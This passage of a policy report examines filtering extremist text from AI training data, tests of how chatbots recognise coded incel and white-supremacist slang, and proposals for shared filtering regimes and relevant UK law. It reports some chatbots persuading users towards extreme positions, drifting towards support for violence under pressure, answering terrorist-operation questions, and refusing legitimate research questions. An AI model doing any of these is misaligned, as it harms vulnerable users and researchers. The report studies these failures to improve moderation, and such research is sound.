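The hardest decision is whether to filter out the movement's names and symbols. They are knowledge, so filtering should work, but the people who most need a model to know them are often those trying to counter the movement. A biology filter involves a similar conflict, since vaccine researchers need some of the same facts as weapon makers. But a list of slogans gives an attacker almost no help, so a developer gains much less by removing it than by removing the biology.

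### The missing experiment

Nikolaev and Mattheis wrote in August 2026 that it is an open question whether developers should remove extremist speech or keep it with proper context. The 4chan experiment offers only indirect evidence, because Li and colleagues chose the board as a source of toxic text and measured toxicity. They did not test whether the models could recite a manifesto, recognise a movement's arguments or answer them.

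In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) added extremist text to an existing language model built for classifying text. They trained it further on about nine million posts from Stormfront, the white supremacist forum, and a similar number from a forum for incels, a misogynist online movement. They then fine-tuned it to rate how radical a text was on a six-level scale. Its score rose from 56.4 to 60.0, and to as much as 62.1 when it also learned to predict the writer's ideology. On a second task, judging how urgently a text called for intervention, training on the incel posts raised the score from 64.6 to 68.1, but training on the Stormfront posts alone brought no improvement.

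The test texts were mainly jihadist and far-right, so some of the benefit carried over from one ideology to another. This suggests that a developer could filter extremist text from a general model's training data and train a separate model for moderators, and de Kock and colleagues recommend specialised models for the two jobs. But their starting model had already seen extremist text, so their results can't show whether later training fully makes up for its absence. Longpre's filtered models had not fully recovered after fine-tuning, though they were fine-tuned only on labelled examples, not on millions of posts.

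Developers' own reports don't supply the missing evidence either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training a language model, followed by separate safety training. It says future filtering will include detection tailored to "individual harms" but doesn't name extremism. It reports the safety work as a whole, so readers can't tell what the filtering contributed.

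Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that sufficiently large models can learn well from very noisy data, and predicted that with enough computation no existing quality filter would beat training on unfiltered Common Crawl. The study was about junk text, not harmful text, but if it is right, developers may eventually drop their quality filters and would then have to justify removing extremist material on safety grounds alone.

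A useful experiment on extremism would need at least three versions of a corpus. The first would be complete, the second would lack pages that promote extremism, and the third would also lack pages that discuss it. Researchers would need to train a model on each version, give every model the same safety training, and then test what the models recite, recognise and refuse. Comparing the second model with the third would show how much harm a filter does when it removes news and scholarship along with propaganda.

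Such an experiment would need only modest compute at a small scale. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 chips. But if one token in 2,000 is extremist, a corpus of 20 billion tokens contains only about 10 million extremist tokens, and removing so few might have no measurable effect on a model that size. A corpus as large as the one O'Brien and colleagues used would contain about 275 million, close to the amount of biology text they used when they tried to retrain their models.

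## Tests of whether models can recognise and counter extremism

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest evidence on extremism itself comes from tests of finished models. Researchers have asked models to interpret coded posts, pick extremist documents out of a corpus and respond to people with hateful or conspiratorial beliefs. The models made many mistakes, some serious. Filtering may have contributed, but several mistakes have simpler explanations.

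### Coded words from two forums

Incels use "roping" to mean suicide and "going ER" to mean committing a mass murder of women, after Elliot Rodger, a killer the movement treats as an icon. de Kock and colleagues had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, translate a post that contained both terms. It translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as feeling extreme distress or rage. A moderator relying on this translation would miss the references to suicide and murder.

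The researchers tested this on a much larger scale, using 19.4 million public posts written up to November 2024 on Stormfront and a forum called Incels. For each forum, they used a statistical method to find 3,050 words that looked characteristic of the group. Doctoral researchers who study these movements then read ten posts for each word and decided whether seeing someone use it elsewhere would make them suspect that the person belonged to the group. Seven open models made the same judgment without any training for the task, and Llama 3.3 did best on both forums.

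| | Incels | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Words the experts confirmed as group language | 1,401 | 399 |
| Llama 3.3's best F1 score | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| F1 score from saying yes to every word (calculated) | 63% | 23% |
| Definitions Llama 3.3 got right when given ten posts | 90.3% | 73.5% |

Llama 3.3's F1 scores were much higher on incel language, but nearly half the words on the Incels list were group language, so even blind guessing scored well there. Incels also build many of their words from a few easily spotted parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without the words containing the seven most common parts, the best Incels score fell to 71.0%.

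Llama 3.3 also had to define words that the experts had confirmed. When the prompt contained only the word and a general explanation of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the incel terms correctly. Adding ten example posts and a description of the forum raised this to 90.3%. For Stormfront, whose members rely more on acronyms and symbols that context doesn't explain, ten posts helped little more than one. Llama 3.3 expanded KLASP, for example, as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", when it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

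All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise more of these words. The answer key is also partly a matter of opinion, since a single expert labelled most of the words for each forum. Three people labelled a trial set and agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.81 for Incels and 0.72 for Stormfront).

### Extremist documents in a corpus

Nikolaev and Mattheis gave their models whole documents from Dolma, which contain more context than a single word. Even so, Llama 3.3 was inconsistent. It flagged 1,356 documents when the prompt contained one definition of extremism, but only 1,262 when the prompt contained that definition and two others. Any document that fits the first definition also fits at least one of the three, so the second number should have been at least as high.

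The choice of definition also affected what the models found. Of the 30 texts that Mattheis read, ten were found with each definition. Five of those found with the UK government's definition were extremist, compared with three for the researcher Schmid's definition and two for the researcher Berger's. Four of Berger's ten were hate speech without extremist narratives, which fits his definition's focus on hostility between groups. Ten texts per definition are too few to rank the definitions, but precision was at most 50% for all three.

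### Answering extremist claims

A moderator may only need to label a post, but a chatbot talking with someone who is drifting towards an extremist movement also has to respond sensibly. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on more than 25,000 conversations that ADL held with six chatbots between August and October 2025. The chatbots were best at rejecting old antisemitic claims, such as that Jews control the media, and usually worst at countering extremist material. The overall scores do not measure extremism alone, because they also cover anti-Zionist bias, a category whose limits people dispute.

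In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two analysts played users who were curious about extremist ideas, already believed them or wanted to act on them. They coded 1,800 responses by type and rated each for risk from 1 to 5.

The table compares five chatbots that appear in both tests. The ADL scores, out of 100, come from *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, an article by the Jewish news agency JNS. The last column gives the share of responses in which the chatbot both challenged the user and offered detailed guidance or sources of help.

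| Chatbot | ADL's overall score | Challenged the user and offered guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80 | 75% |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 50 | 62% |
| Gemini | 49 | 51% |
| Llama | 31 | at most 22% |

The chatbots rank in the same order in both columns, although the two organisations used different prompts and ran their tests at different times. This suggests that the differences between the chatbots are real. But the companies have since released newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to their current products.

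About one in 30 responses from the nine mainstream chatbots was high-risk. The tenth chatbot, Arya, gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. It comes from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Some of this rise may be due to the method, because the analysts pressed harder when a chatbot accepted a harmful claim.

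Experts don't always agree on what a chatbot should do in such conversations. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attack, has tested 11 chatbots with a benchmark called Elevate. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), one of the benchmark's designers says that a model fails a conversation when most of the judges fail it, because requiring unanimity would ignore real disagreement about risk. Any score for countering extremism therefore depends partly on who the judges are.

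A chatbot that can argue against extremism may also argue for it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people of harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any trick to get around its safeguards. Yet in Dukić and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 challenged the user and offered guidance in about half of its responses, so it evidently recognised many of the same ideas as harmful when a user expressed them.

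### Changing people's minds

Psychologists have used AI dialogues to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, which often form part of extremist ideologies. In the original experiments, participants named a theory they believed and gave their evidence. The AI summarised their account, participants rated how strongly they believed the summary, and the AI then tried to change their minds.

*Just the Facts* (2026), which investigates why these dialogues work, points out a weakness in this measure. A participant might believe that a government staged an attack and cite how quickly a building collapsed. The summary will probably mention the collapse. If the AI explains the collapse convincingly, the participant may give the summary a lower rating and still believe that the government staged the attack. The study therefore includes a version with a more general summary. A control group also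 talks to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, to check whether belief would have fallen anyway.

A model needs different knowledge for these experiments than for moderation. The participant explains the theory, so the model need not have seen it before, but it has to know the facts about the event. A filter that kept news reports and rebuttals would therefore probably do little harm to this use.

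It's also unclear how far results from study participants who agree to discuss a conspiracy theory would apply to committed members of a violent movement. These members may have no interest in hearing the other side, and may try to win the model over instead. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), chatbots that had been talking to a persuasive "influencer" reported more support for violent protest and more willingness to go to war. These answers may only reflect a tendency to continue a conversation in the same spirit, but that tendency would still make a chatbot badly suited to changing an extremist's mind.

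### Is filtering to blame?

de Kock and colleagues suggest that models struggle with extremist language because developers commonly remove toxic text before training. The controlled experiments on toxic text make this plausible. But the seven models in the forum study were finished products. The researchers had no unfiltered versions to compare them with, and few developers describe their filters in detail.

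A word's rarity could cause the same errors. Only 3,827 people posted on Incels in 2024, and they keep inventing words such as "chadstralian" and "mayofoid". Even unfiltered training data from the whole web might contain such a word only a handful of times, or not at all if someone coined it after the developer collected the data.

The terms that Llama 3.3 got wrong also have public explanations. Wiktionary has an entry for "go ER", and ADL explains KLASP in its list of hate symbols. A filter that removed only posts by extremists would have left both pages in the corpus. A cruder filter may have removed them too, or the model may have trained on them without retaining such rare facts.

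To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same models to define equally rare and recent slang from a harmless forum, such as one for gamers. If the models did just as badly, rarity would probably be the cause. If they did clearly worse on the extremist slang, filtering or post-training would be more likely.

Post-training could also cause errors. Llama 3.3 sometimes refused to define a word on the grounds that it was hate speech, mainly when the prompt didn't mention that the request was for research. Such a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have defined the word.

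The prompt also affects a model's score, even when its training stays the same. Giving Llama 3.3 the full instructions that de Kock and colleagues had written for their human experts raised its F1 score by about ten points on both forums. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that giving a model a fictional persona with particular political views changed how readily it labelled content as hateful. The changes were consistent but small, usually a few percentage points.

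A filter on English text also does not explain well why some failures depend on the language of the question. In March 2026, ADL asked four chatbots eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, in English and Persian. According to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026), all four rejected antisemitic claims less reliably in Persian. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. The chatbots had enough information to give better answers but did not use it in Persian.

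This weakness may extend beyond extremism. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) tested models on classification tasks unrelated to extremism, and most did worst in Arabic on three of the four tasks. Leaving extremist English text in the training data would not fix poor performance in Arabic.

Some failures have nothing to do with recognising extremism. Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of questions that an attacker might ask to more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed, under a strict standard where one complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. Some prompts began with the user announcing, "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm." That announcement contained no slang to decode, so more extremist training data would not have made the user's purpose any clearer.

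ADL's results fit this pattern. The chatbots it tested did best on survey questions and worst when asked to summarise a document. Some could reject an antisemitic claim when asked about it directly, but would summarise an article making a similar claim and supply arguments in its favour. Filtering is a more plausible cause of the vocabulary errors than of these summarising failures, but nobody has measured how much it contributes even to the vocabulary errors.

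### Teaching recognition in post-training

If filtering does weaken recognition, a developer could keep propaganda out of pretraining and later add a smaller, labelled set of extremist examples, so that the material comes with an explanation of what it is. Labels can also teach a model distinctions that it would not learn from unlabelled text. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared models that sort reports of attacks by type. General models identified bombings almost as well as models fine-tuned for the job, but they nearly always failed on the category "Unknown", with F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.09. The fine-tuned models scored 0.61 and 0.65 because they had learned from labelled examples when human coders used that category.

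What counts as "extremist" similarly depends on human decisions, so examples should help a model recognise it. But they may not replace everything that a filtered model missed, since fine-tuning did not fully restore recognition of toxic text in the 2023 filtering experiments.

The labelling need not be expensive. de Kock and colleagues paid their experts $37 an hour. If each word took two minutes, labelling the 6,100 words from both forums would take about 200 hours and cost around $7,500. The resulting list would cover only two movements, almost entirely in English, and would soon need updating. Labelling also requires people to read violent and hateful posts for hours, which can harm them.

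Ordinary users would benefit most from this approach because the knowledge would be built into the chatbot they already use. A parent who found "roping" in a child's messages could ask what it meant and get a correct answer. But developers also use post-training to teach refusal, and a model that learned to refuse questions containing the word would be useless to the parent, a moderator or a researcher.

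### Supplying reference material

A moderator can instead put the missing information in the prompt. This approach has the best evidence of the three. Ten example posts and a description of the forum doubled the share of incel terms that Llama 3.3 defined correctly. It also worked for the models trained without data on dangerous biology, so it can help even after deliberate filtering. For hate speech more broadly, *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) cites earlier research in which information about the targeted community and the type of hate improved accuracy by 20–30%.

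The material has to suit the task. When de Kock and colleagues added example posts to the classification test, most models found more of the coded words but also wrongly flagged more ordinary ones. Examples can also mislead, as with "Apache", which refers to a transphobic meme, although all ten posts the researchers supplied were about actual helicopters. An expert-written glossary would avoid this problem and also explain acronyms such as KLASP.

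Somebody has to write and update that glossary. GIFCT's member companies could share one through Compass, their members' portal. According to GIFCT (2026), its investigators' group helped to create Compass in 2025, and the portal organises expert resources and background information. Smaller platforms outside GIFCT would need another source.

Long prompts also cost more to run. Ten posts of up to 300 characters can add 3,000 characters to a prompt, while the typical Incels post has 44. A platform that added ten posts to every prompt would process up to 70 times as much text, so it would probably have to reserve the method for posts that a cheaper system has flagged, and that system would still miss coded phrases made of ordinary words.

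Reference material is less helpful to ordinary users, who rarely have ten forum posts available. A chatbot with web search could find the Wiktionary entry for "go ER", but only if it recognised that the phrase needed looking up. Llama 3.3 gave a fluent but wrong translation, with no sign that anything was missing.

### A separate specialist model

The third approach, which de Kock and colleagues recommend, is to keep extremist text out of the general model and use it to train a separate one for moderators. The forum posts that helped their specialist model rate radical texts also helped with hate speech. Training on Stormfront posts improved detection of hatred against immigrants, and training on Incels posts improved detection of misogyny. Gains were smaller in French because the posts were mostly in English, so a platform would need material in each language it moderates.

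A specialised model can be small. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples beat GPT-4 used without such training on three of the four tasks. A small model needs little enough computing power to run on every post. De Kock and colleagues used a type that sorts text but isn't designed to write it, so a stolen copy would be of little direct use for producing propaganda.

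For the same reason, it can't explain a post to a moderator or talk to someone who is being drawn into a movement. A general chatbot would have to do that, perhaps with a specialist checking the conversation and alerting it to coded phrases. The tests reviewed here did not cover this combination. The chatbot might receive a correct warning about "roping" and still give a poor answer, as many models did when the user's meaning was plain.

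The operator would also have to store the extremist text the developer had removed, control who could use it, and collect new posts as the slang changed. A large platform could afford this, but a small platform, or a researcher studying a movement the specialist model did not cover, would depend on others to maintain the model and grant access.

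## What a shared regime for training data would need

A small developer would need specialists, labelled examples and regular updates to filter extremist text out of its corpus, much as a small platform would for its own detection model. Developers could share that work, as GIFCT's members share hashes. But a filtering error has different consequences in a training corpus than on a platform, so developers would have to choose carefully which parts of GIFCT's system to copy.

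### Platforms and pretraining compared

| | Platform using the shared database | Developer filtering a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Whom an error harms | The person who posted the item, and their audience | People who later use the model |
| Who finds out | The user, who can appeal | Usually nobody |
| How to undo it | Restore the post | Train a new model, or repair the old one in part |
| Room for members to differ | Each member decides what to do about each match | Each developer decides before training, for everyone who uses the model |
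| Access to the original | Often none, because members delete their files | Usually good for web pages |

The biggest difference is how easily a mistaken removal can be reversed. A platform that has kept a file can restore it as soon as a user wins an appeal. If a developer learns that its filter dropped thousands of survivors' testimonies, it can include them in the training data for its next model, but the current model still lacks them. Adding the missing text to a prompt can help. Further training may not help much, given how well O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted it. That resistance is useful when the filter has removed text about weapons, but it could also make mistakes hard to correct.

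Platforms can't always reverse mistaken removals either. Participants in the Global Network Initiative discussion warned that removed content may be impossible to recover, even when it has value as evidence.

Dropped training data is often easier to audit than the shared hash database, because much of the text comes from Common Crawl, which keeps its old crawls. If a developer records the address and crawl date of every page it drops, an auditor can usually retrieve the page later. For many entries in the hash database, nobody can retrieve the original material. Auditors can't use this method for licensed books or private collections.

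Notifying site owners that their pages were dropped is harder. A developer could publish the address of every dropped page, but this would give extremists a directory, the same problem LAION faced with its links to abuse images. A lookup service would be safer, because a newspaper or a human rights archive would have to prove that it owned a site before learning which of its pages the filter had dropped.

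### What developers already share

Developers already share some filters informally. Arnett and colleagues point out that the teams behind FineWeb and Meta's Llama 3 both dropped pages from sites on blocklists such as UT1. C4's word list is also public, but anyone who reuses a shared blocklist or word list inherits its mistakes.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, runs a more formal arrangement. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, but it does not cover extremist content.

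The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members kept the scope of their information sharing narrow because, with an open-ended mandate, they might send each other a lot of useless information and still fail to reach the people who needed it. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as testing models or defending against data poisoning.

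The Frontier Model Forum's members have also produced test datasets on biological and cyber risks and plan to share some material too sensitive to publish, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) discusses filtering training data about weapons and cyberattacks but does not propose a common filter. It warns that removing all science with dangerous uses would make models much less useful, and that a model may still work out dangerous information from harmless pieces.

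GIFCT is closer to the subject, and five of its members offer AI services. A December 2025 report from its AI working group (GIFCT, 2025) lists fine-tuning on terrorist and violent extremist datasets as one way to make models safer. The report notes that this requires complex and sensitive data and that small companies often lack the resources for safety work. GIFCT plans a members' hub with a tagged dataset and joint test scenarios so that developers can compare their models consistently. The report doesn't suggest filtering pretraining data or checking it against hashes. The 2026 working group themes that GIFCT announced in February do not include AI.

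ROOST, a non-profit launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025, builds free safety software. Its review tool, Coop, works with Meta's open-source hash-matching program, which can check uploads against lists of terrorist content. Both tools are designed for platforms, so an AI developer would have to adapt them to a training corpus of billions of pages.

People who discuss AI safety online have also suggested a cleaned version of Common Crawl, or one with dangerous pages labeled. Either would reach many developers at once, because so many start from Common Crawl.

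None of these organisations has publicly proposed a shared pretraining filter for extremist text, so arguments about one are mostly extrapolations from GIFCT's experience and the filtering experiments.

### The case for sharing

Sharing would save money, mainly on the people who know the movements, languages and slogans, because they cost more than computing. Saltman and Gilmour (2025) suggest in the GIFCT policy brief *Artificial Intelligence* that common taxonomies would let smaller developers adopt proven methods at a lower cost.

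According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, an unnamed company with tens of millions of users estimated that switching to Coop had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. This is only a rough guide to the possible savings, because it is a single estimate and concerns software for reviewing posts, which is easier to share than judgment about what counts as extremist. A small developer can also already avoid most of the work by training on a public corpus that someone else has filtered.

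A second argument is consistency. If one company removes attack manuals and another doesn't, a would-be attacker can use the second company's model. GIFCT's working group makes a similar point about models that lack safeguards, including open-source ones. But a voluntary scheme would not bind the companies most likely to cause trouble, such as Gab, which makes the chatbot Arya and is unlikely to join. People can also keep using models they have already downloaded. Consistency among careful developers might stop some casual misuse but would do little against a determined group.

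The best argument for sharing is that it would allow common audits. Many developers now describe their filters only vaguely, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found, so outsiders can't compare them. Outsiders could compare even different filters if every developer ran its own on the same documents and published the results.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that a shared filter would copy its mistakes into every model. Suppose ten developers filter their training data, and each filter wrongly drops 5% of survivors' testimonies. The chance that a particular testimony is missing from all ten training sets is one in 20 if the developers share a filter, but about one in ten trillion if they use separate filters that err independently. The average model loses 5% of the testimonies either way, but with separate filters, a user who gets a poor answer from one model may get a better one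 from another.

Real filters don't err independently, because developers build them from similar data, but the filters Stranisci and Hardmeier compared still differed a good deal.

Supporters of sharing could reply that most facts appear on many pages, so losing one page rarely matters. This is a good reply for a list of specific documents but a weaker one for a classifier, because a classifier that mistakes quoted threats for real ones will drop every report that quotes them, and the facts may disappear with the reports. Supporters could also point out that developers already copy one another's blocklists, and that a list with an owner and regular audits would be better.

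Critics of GIFCT would probably also object to the concentration of power. A few large companies have most of the expertise, so smaller developers would tend to accept their choices, as many smaller platforms accept the hashes that large ones add. The large companies would then influence what most models' training data includes about political movements. Giving outsiders votes and publishing the rules would help.

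Governments might also put pressure on a shared regime. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, the official review of British terrorism law, Hall (2025) warns against banning organisations to mark disapproval of their ideas. Hall cites Turkey, which treated users of the encrypted messaging app ByLock as members of a banned organisation. If a government persuaded a shared regime to add a separatist movement's writings to its list, models in every country could be trained without them, and nobody would receive a removal notice.

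The regime could refuse suggestions from governments or publish them, but neither measure would help much if a law required developers to use the list. Some variety among developers is the best protection against that, and a shared filter would reduce it. These objections are much weaker if developers share only rules or tests, because each would still build and run its own filter.

### Hashes of known texts

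A shared list of known texts would suit a small number of famous documents, especially attackers' manifestos and attack manuals. Developers could check for these with the near-duplicate detection methods they already use.

Such a list could avoid GIFCT's difficulty in verifying entries because it would be short. If three specialists each spent an hour on each of 200 texts, the work would take 600 hours in total, or about 15 working weeks for one person. GIFCT would need far longer to check 408,000 images, videos and texts, even if it had all the files.

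But like the shared database, the list would not take context into account. Developers would therefore need to exempt courts, archives and news sites before deleting anything, and review the remaining matches where they could.

One safeguard that the Global Network Initiative suggests for platforms, preventing bulk downloads of such databases, would also be awkward for AI developers. A developer can't send billions of pages to an outside service one at a time, so it would need its own copy of the list. If the list covered only a few hundred well-known manifestos, the risk would be small, because anyone who stole the fingerprints would learn little. A large list of obscure material would be more sensitive.

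### A shared classifier

A classifier could find paraphrases a list would miss, but its errors would be harder to correct than those in GIFCT's database, because it has no entries to remove and its makers may not know why it dropped a page. Accuracy would also be a problem, as it was for HarmFormer.

Releasing filtering classifiers openly would help somewhat. Arnett and colleagues note that developers have often filtered training data with proprietary classifiers that outsiders can't inspect, such as Google's SafeSearch, which DeepMind used for its Gopher model. Each developer could test an open classifier on its own data and choose its own cut-off. But propagandists could also test their pages against it and rewrite them until they passed.

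The better version of this idea is for developers to share a filtering tool while each decides what to filter. ROOST distributes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that classifies text according to a policy its user writes. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Khan, 2025) notes that platforms using ROOST's software keep control of their own policies. Developers could likewise use the same model with different rules, which would preserve some of the variety among developers.

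Such a model would still take too much compute to run on every page, so a classifier that needs less compute would have to select the pages first. Chen and colleagues tried this combination, and it failed.

### Written criteria

Developers could share rules on what to remove and let each company apply them. This would avoid the most direct way errors spread through the shared database, because one company's misreading of a page would affect only its own corpus. But shared rules could repeat GIFCT's trouble with vague labels, so they would need precise wording.

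*Pile of Law* (2022), which describes a large collection of legal text for training models, suggests basing filters on standards that lawyers have developed and debated over a long time. Hall reports that in Britain, the statutory definition of terrorism has proved workable, whereas proposals to ban groups for "extremism" tend to fail because nobody can find a satisfactory legal definition.

A regime limited to terrorism would be too narrow. Hall (2026) observes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that the Southport attack on a dance class had many features of that year's terrorist cases, although the authorities did not classify it as terrorism. A rule that depended on the official classification would not cover anything such an attacker had written.

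The experiments on filtering suggest two categories that would avoid this problem, because neither requires a definition of extremism. The first is practical instructions for attacks, which are dangerous whatever the author believes. The second is full copies of manifestos by people who carried out or attempted a mass killing. The criteria would leave out glorification, the largest and vaguest label in GIFCT's database, and would explicitly exempt news, scholarship, testimony and arguments against extremism.

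Some developers would want a much broader list. They could remove more on their own and disclose that they do. Saltman and Gilmour recommend studying how differences between definitions affect AI safety, and these disclosures would give researchers examples to study.

### Test sets for each developer's own filter

A shared test set would contain documents that specialists had labelled. Each developer would run its own filter on them and report how many harmful documents it caught and how many useful ones it dropped. A mistake in the test set would distort the scores, but it would affect what a developer removes from its corpus only if the developer tuned its filter to the test set.

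This option avoids more of GIFCT's failures than the other three. Reviewers would have the original files, developers could disagree openly, and the results would include errors as well as counts of what the filters caught. Developers would also learn what their filters missed, which is hard to measure by sampling. If one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful, as Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for Dolma, a random sample of 1,000 documents will contain none about 60% of the time.

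The documents should be real web pages, because artificial ones may have misled Chen and colleagues about their classifiers. ROOST plans to develop test datasets with specialist organisations in 2027, and it also wants to move beyond artificial examples. Its datasets are for moderation, but the harder ones might also be useful for testing filters for training data.

The test set would need difficult documents of several kinds, including news reports that quote threats, long scholarly quotations, survivors' accounts and court records. It should also cover more than one ideology. Hall puts the terrorist threat in Great Britain at roughly 75% Islamist and 25% extreme right-wing, yet the 30 texts that Mattheis read from Dolma included no jihadist material. A test set with the same mix as an English web corpus could miss a filter's failures on jihadist propaganda.

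Like GIFCT's database, a test set would go out of date as slang and movements changed. Developers might also tune their filters to it. The organisers could keep part of it secret, replace some documents every year, and put a unique string in each document so that developers could recognise leaked copies and exclude them from training data.

A good score would show only that a filter sorts documents well. Developers would still have to test the trained model to learn whether it could recognise and answer extremist claims.

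### Labelling and keeping what a filter finds

Developers have alternatives to deleting everything a filter flags. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests using language models to rewrite harmful text, or adding new text to offset its effects. Rewriting can lose the facts, as it did with the lynching postcard. Developers can also keep the original and add a short label, for example one saying that a page is propaganda and which group produced it.

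Labels are also easier to share fairly. One developer could delete every page labelled as propaganda, while another kept the pages with their labels. If a label proved wrong, both could correct it before training their next models. But a model trained on labelled propaganda may still memorise and recite it, and nobody has tested whether such labels help models recognise extremist material. Developers should therefore be more reluctant to keep weapon instructions than ambiguous political writing.

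When developers do delete documents from training data, they could keep copies under controlled access. Storing them would cost little. Dolma's estimated 2.5 million extremist and hateful documents would take up about 12 gigabytes if they averaged five kilobytes each. Even if a filter also flagged 50 million innocent documents, the whole archive would fit on an ordinary external drive.

A developer could use the archive to investigate complaints, restore wrongly removed pages to its next corpus, or train a specialist model for vetted moderators. But the archive would be a target for hackers, like the central store that some of BSR's interviewees opposed. For ordinary web pages, a developer could keep only their addresses, crawl dates and hashes, and retrieve a page from Common Crawl when an auditor needed it.

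### What British law allows

Keeping the files also carries legal risk. In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defence. The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 specified that this includes journalism, academic research, and cases where the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained such information.

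A developer that has scraped billions of pages can plausibly say it didn't know about one bomb-making manual. Once its filter has flagged the manual, the developer has reason to believe it is there and needs another excuse for keeping a copy. The Act doesn't mention safety testing by a company. A court might still accept it, because the Act's list of excuses is open-ended, but deleting the manual is legally safer than keeping it for an auditor.

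Section 58 probably covers much less of the material that merely praises violence, because it applies to information that would be useful to an attacker. Sharing copies could involve other offences. Section 54 makes it an offence to provide weapons training, which includes making instructions available, though people who can prove they acted wholly for a purpose other than terrorism have a defence. The Terrorism Act 2006 has separate offences for distributing terrorist publications.

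A university would have a clearer legal basis than a company for holding a test set in the UK, provided the work was academic research. Developers could send their filters to the university, which would run them and return only the scores, so the files would not have to be sent to every company. But a court might not count routine commercial audits as research, so an explicit legal defence for approved safety testing would be more reliable.

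Hall has suggested a ban on creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. A classifier built for moderators shouldn't fall under such a ban, but researchers who train an extremist chatbot to test their defences would want a clear exemption.

### Fixed scope and published error rates

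GIFCT's experience suggests that any shared list or set of criteria should have a fixed scope and an expiry date. Each entry could lapse after two years, for example, unless reviewers renewed it. Expiry would also cover entries from companies that had left the scheme, which GIFCT's published rules don't address. The organisers would have to publish their reasons and invite objections before adding a category, as GIFCT did in 2021.

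Every version of the list should have a number, and developers should state which version they used. If someone later found a serious mistake, outsiders could work out which models it had affected. A correction would reach only models trained afterward, so reviews should happen before large training runs where possible.

Independent reviewers could measure wrong removals by reading a random sample of what each filter dropped. They would need separate results for different kinds of text, because a filter could look accurate overall and still remove most testimony from survivors. If they read 400 documents for each combination of five kinds of text and four languages, they could estimate each of the 20 error rates to within about five percentage points. If two people each spent five minutes on every document, at the $37 an hour that de Kock and colleagues paid, the reading would cost about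 $50,000, less than a quarter of what GIFCT spent on its database and incident response in 2025.

The reviewers should publish how they chose the documents, how many they read, how often they disagreed and how many removals they thought were wrong. Without this information, people could misread the results the way they misread Amazon's reports.
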